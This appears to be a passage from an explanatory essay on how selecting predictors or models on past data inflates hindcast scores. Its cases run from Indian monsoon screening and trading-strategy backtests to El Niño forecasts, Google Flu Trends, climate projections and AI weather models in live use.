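The bound is tightest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

| Skill-free models tried | 10 | 45 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the average best score | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Average best score if the models are independent | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

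These figures are in standard errors, so the amount of inflation depends heavily on the length of the record. Over 40 years, the correlation between a skill-free annual forecast and the outcomes has a standard error of about 0.16. The best of 200 such forecasts will, on average, have a correlation of about 0.42, which would look like respectable skill in seasonal forecasting.

### Screening predictors of the Indian monsoon

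Gilbert Walker, who ran India's weather service and tried to forecast the monsoon, described in 1914 how testing more predictors makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. If one chance correlation stays below a threshold with probability $c$, then $m$ independent ones all stay below it with probability $c^m$. With 20 independent predictors that have no real skill and a 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant.

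*Screening* means choosing predictors because they correlate strongly with the quantity to be forecast. In the lecture *Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction*, DelSole (2010) tested it on Indian summer rainfall. He mapped the correlation between the rainfall and sea temperatures around the world in the preceding months, then turned two such maps into two predictors. A regression on them explained 74% of the variance in rainfall for 1950–1989, and cross-validation also gave good results. In the withheld years, 1990–2006, the correlation between forecast and observed rainfall was −0.12. Cross-validation did not reveal this lack of skill because the maps had been made with data from the years it left out.

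DelSole then screened random numbers. The best of 200 random series had a correlation of 0.38 with the rainfall over 57 years, close to the 0.36 expected on average for the best of 200. A regression on the best six had about the same cross-validated error for 1981–2004 as the predictors used for the India Meteorological Department's May 2006 forecast. Real forecasters may search even more widely, since DelSole estimated that maps of seven weather variables for a single month contain about 500 independent series.

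The department's forecasts for 1999–2007 had a correlation of −0.42 with the observed rainfall. With only nine years of data, the correlation for a forecast with no skill would fall between −0.66 and 0.66 in 95% of cases, so the result is consistent with no skill but doesn't show that the forecasts were worse than chance.

*Rethinking Indian monsoon rainfall prediction in the context of recent global warming* agrees that operational forecasts had little skill in 1989–2012 but attributes this to a changed climate. It argues that the models missed new sources of predictability, including a type of El Niño centred further west. Researchers proposed this explanation after the forecasts failed, when they could look for predictors that would have worked, so selection may have affected it too. A better test would fit the same method to records ending in different years. If selection explains the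 low skill, skill should drop after the end of each record, whereas a changed climate should make it drop at about the same date for all of them.

### Trading strategies

Finance has unusually direct evidence on selection because an analyst can test thousands of trading strategies on the same past prices. The usual score is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. For a strategy with no skill tested on $y$ years of data, the annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$.

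Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) use this in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* to calculate how long a backtest must be. To keep the expected Sharpe ratio of the best of $N$ skill-free strategies below 1, the record must last at least $E[M]^2$ years. For 45 strategies that is about $2.2^2$, or 5 years, so they advise trying no more than 45 variations on five years of daily data and no more than seven on two years. Analysts rarely report how many variations they tried, so investors usually can't apply the rule. Bailey and colleagues also point out that live returns can be negative on average if the market tends to reverse the chance movements that made the strategy look good.

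Holding out the last part of the record helps little if the analyst keeps revising the strategy until it passes. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, propose a different check:

1. Cut the record into an even number of blocks, such as 16.
2. Use half the blocks to choose a strategy and the other half to test it. There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 blocks like this.
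3. For each division, find the variation with the best score on the first half and see how it ranks on the second.
4. Count how often it ranks below the median. This share is the estimated probability of overfitting.

The method needs the results of every variation, including those the analyst abandoned. It also mixes early and late blocks, so it is a weak test of whether a strategy will keep working when the market changes.

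Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, examined 888 strategies written by users of the trading platform Quantopian, each with at least six months of later data. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratio. Strategies that users had backtested more often fell further short of their backtests, as expected from selection. The relationship is weak partly because of noise. Over six months, the Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so if the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even those true ratios would explain only 11% of the variation in the results.

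Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, compared backtests with live results for 215 strategies that investment banks offered to clients. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73%. The fall was more than 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. This suggests overfitting, because complex strategies have more settings to adjust, and a bad market alone would not produce the difference. Some decline was likely even without any tuning, because banks choose to launch products whose backtests look good.

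In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) separated the effect of selection from the effect of people acting on a forecast. They followed 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict share returns. Returns from trading on these characteristics were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication than in the original data, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of selection, and attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. Returns fell less among shares that are expensive or risky to trade, which supports this interpretation.

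### El Niño forecasts

Betting on an El Niño cannot change it, so that explanation does not apply to forecasts of Pacific temperatures. *Deterministic skill of ENSO predictions from the North American Multimodel Ensemble* (Barnston, Tippett and colleagues, 2017) compared the ensemble's eight models with a larger collection whose live forecasts IRI and the Climate Prediction Center publish. The table gives average correlations between forecast and observed Niño 3.4 temperatures, by lead time to the middle of a three-month season.

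| Lead (months) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published collection, live, 2002–2011 (12 models) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Published collection, hindcasts, 1981–2010 (7 models) | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| North American group, hindcasts, 2002–2011 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| North American group, hindcasts, 1982–2010 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

In the published collection, live forecasts nearly matched the hindcasts up to 3.5 months ahead, but their correlation was 0.23 lower at 7.5 months. The live and hindcast scores come from different sets of models and years, so the gap does not reflect hindcast inflation alone.

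In *Skill of Real-Time Seasonal ENSO Model Predictions During 2002-11*, Barnston, Tippett and colleagues (2012) found that live forecasts had somewhat lower skill than those of less advanced models in the 1980s and 1990s. Their hindcasts for 1981–2011 showed that predictability varied from decade to decade and was low in the live period. After they adjusted for this, the live forecasts were slightly better than those of earlier decades. Barnston's slides on the study, *Skill of Real-time Seasonal ENSO Model Predictions during 2002-2011*, attribute especially poor results in 2004–2007 to low variability in the Pacific.

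Low variability reduces the correlation even if forecast errors stay the same size. Suppose the predictable part of the temperature makes up 64% of its variance, which allows a correlation of 0.8. If the variance of that part halves while the unpredictable part stays the same, the best possible correlation falls to 0.69.

The North American models complicate this explanation. Up to 7.5 months ahead, their hindcasts for 2002–2011 were slightly better than those for the whole of 1982–2010, so the decade does not seem to have been harder for them. These models and their ocean data may have been good enough to cope with it, but their developers also knew what had happened in those years, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Barnston and colleagues think the hindcasts had only a slight advantage over live forecasts. *RE: Are the models tuned with historical data?*, a forecaster's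 reply to a reader on the US government's climate.gov site, gives the same view of physics-based models, whose developers tune only some of their parameters. The forecaster expects a larger gap for statistical models, which learn everything from past data.

One statistical method for forecasting El Niño has continued to perform well in live use. *Evaluation of the real-time El Niño forecasts by the climate network approach* (Bunde, Ludescher and Schellnhuber, 2024) reports that the method, which gives about a year's warning, correctly predicted the onsets in 2013, 2017 and 2022, with one false alarm in 2019. Four warnings placed at random among the twelve years from 2011 to 2022 would have had about a 2% chance of catching all three onsets. This is good evidence, but the sample is small, the evaluators invented the method, and a method that failed might have attracted less attention.

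### Seasonal climate forecasts

IRI's early seasonal forecasts show how a hindcast can affect live forecasts by setting a model's confidence. *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI’s Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, by Barnston, Li and colleagues, scored live forecasts from late 1997 to 2008, which gave probabilities that a season would be below, near or above normal. IRI weighted its atmospheric models by their skill in runs covering about 50 past years. Those runs used observed sea temperatures, but live forecasts had to use predicted ones.

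The forecasters knew about this problem and toned down the models' probabilities before publishing them. Barnston and colleagues scored both the original and the toned-down probabilities for forecasts over tropical land made half a month ahead. The skill score extends the Brier skill score to ordered categories and is measured against climatology. The slope is how many percentage points the observed frequency of above-normal seasons rises when the forecast probability rises by one percentage point, and its ideal value is 1.

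| | Raw model output | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, skill score | −0.019 | 0.011 |
| Rainfall, slope | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Temperature, skill score | 0.188 | 0.174 |
| Temperature, slope | 0.51 | 0.97 |

The models' raw output was roughly twice as confident as it should have been. Barnston and colleagues attribute this partly to the use of observed sea temperatures. They didn't have matching hindcasts with predicted temperatures for all the models, so they couldn't measure how much this contributed.

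The changing climate also made temperature forecasts less accurate. Above-normal temperatures occurred in 68% of the tropical cases, but the published forecasts gave them an average probability of 43%. The models used fixed, outdated greenhouse gas concentrations, and "normal" was defined using earlier decades. The raw output had a higher temperature skill score than the published forecasts because it favoured warm conditions more strongly. Across all land, temperature skill fell from 0.113 at a lead time of half a month to 0.059 at 3.5 months, and rainfall skill fell from 0.006 to 0.003.

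Even with longer live records, it is still unclear whether seasonal forecasts have improved. In *Evaluating seasonal forecast improvements over the past two decades*, O'Reilly, MacLeod and colleagues (2025) examined 20 years of live winter forecasts from ECMWF, the UK Met Office and Météo-France. They found a hint of improvement outside the tropics but couldn't rule out that the climate had become easier to predict. They therefore compared older and newer models on hindcasts of the same years, so that differences in how predictable each year was wouldn't affect the result. The newer models showed clear gains in the tropics, but this comparison can't show whether they benefited from hindsight.

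### A flu forecast that failed

Google Flu Trends estimated current flu levels in the United States from internet searches, a week or two before the official figures came out. Its developers screened 50 million search terms against 1,152 data points and kept 45 of them. On data they had held back, mostly from a single winter, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

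Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that live estimates from Google Flu Trends were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, the system estimated more than twice the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Part of the failure probably comes from how the search terms were selected, since some may have tracked winter rather than flu. The system also changed as Google altered its search engine, including the searches it suggested to users. News coverage of flu could prompt searches by healthy people. Lazer and colleagues couldn't determine how much each cause contributed, partly because Google had not published the search terms.

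### Climate projections

Projections of global warming have held up well. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten agreed with observations within the margin of uncertainty.

A projection can also miss because it is based on the wrong emissions. In 1988, for example, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA projected too much warming in their middle scenario, largely because they expected some greenhouse gases to increase faster than they did. These included chlorofluorocarbons, which governments restricted under the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. To allow for such errors, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of *radiative forcing*, the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. On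 this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

This method can distinguish errors in assumptions about human behaviour from errors in the climate model's response, which few of the other comparisons can do. The models also had little opportunity to overfit, because most of the warming they predicted had not happened yet. But the 17 projections are far from independent tests, because they all concern the warming of one planet over overlapping decades.

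### AI weather models in live use

Selection should inflate hindcast scores less for weather forecasts than for monsoon forecasts or trading strategies. It can raise a score by only a few standard errors, and a year of global weather forecasts contains so many cases that the standard error is small. Live results for AI models broadly fit this. GraphCast's developers reported that it beat ECMWF's physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time in hindcasts of 2018. It still had a lower root-mean-square error than the physics-based model in Bonavita and Geer's comparison for the year to February 2025.

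In June 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its cyclone model's five-day track forecasts for 2023 and 2024 had been, on average, 140 km closer to the storms' actual positions than those of ECMWF's ensemble. The US National Hurricane Center then used the model during the 2025 Atlantic season. A preliminary tally by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami put its average five-day error at about 165 nautical miles (306 km), against about 360 (667 km) for the main US physics-based model. The live result supports the claim that the model is good, but the hindcast compared it with a different model, so the two results can't show whether its advantage shrank. The live sample was also small, with only 13 named storms.

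The risk of selection is greater when developers adapt a general model to a local need, such as predicting when the rains will start, where the local record may contain only one onset a year. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, warn that predicting future weather is often much harder than predicting past weather in hindcasts. In their hypothetical example, a group uses its held-out test years to choose a model's inputs, and the live forecasts then do much worse than the test suggested.

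Checking an AI model against rain gauges that its developers didn't use doesn't help if the readings come from the training years. Aitken and colleagues ask forecast providers to disclose how the live system differs from the hindcast system, report changes to the forecast regions, thresholds or lead times, and archive live forecasts.
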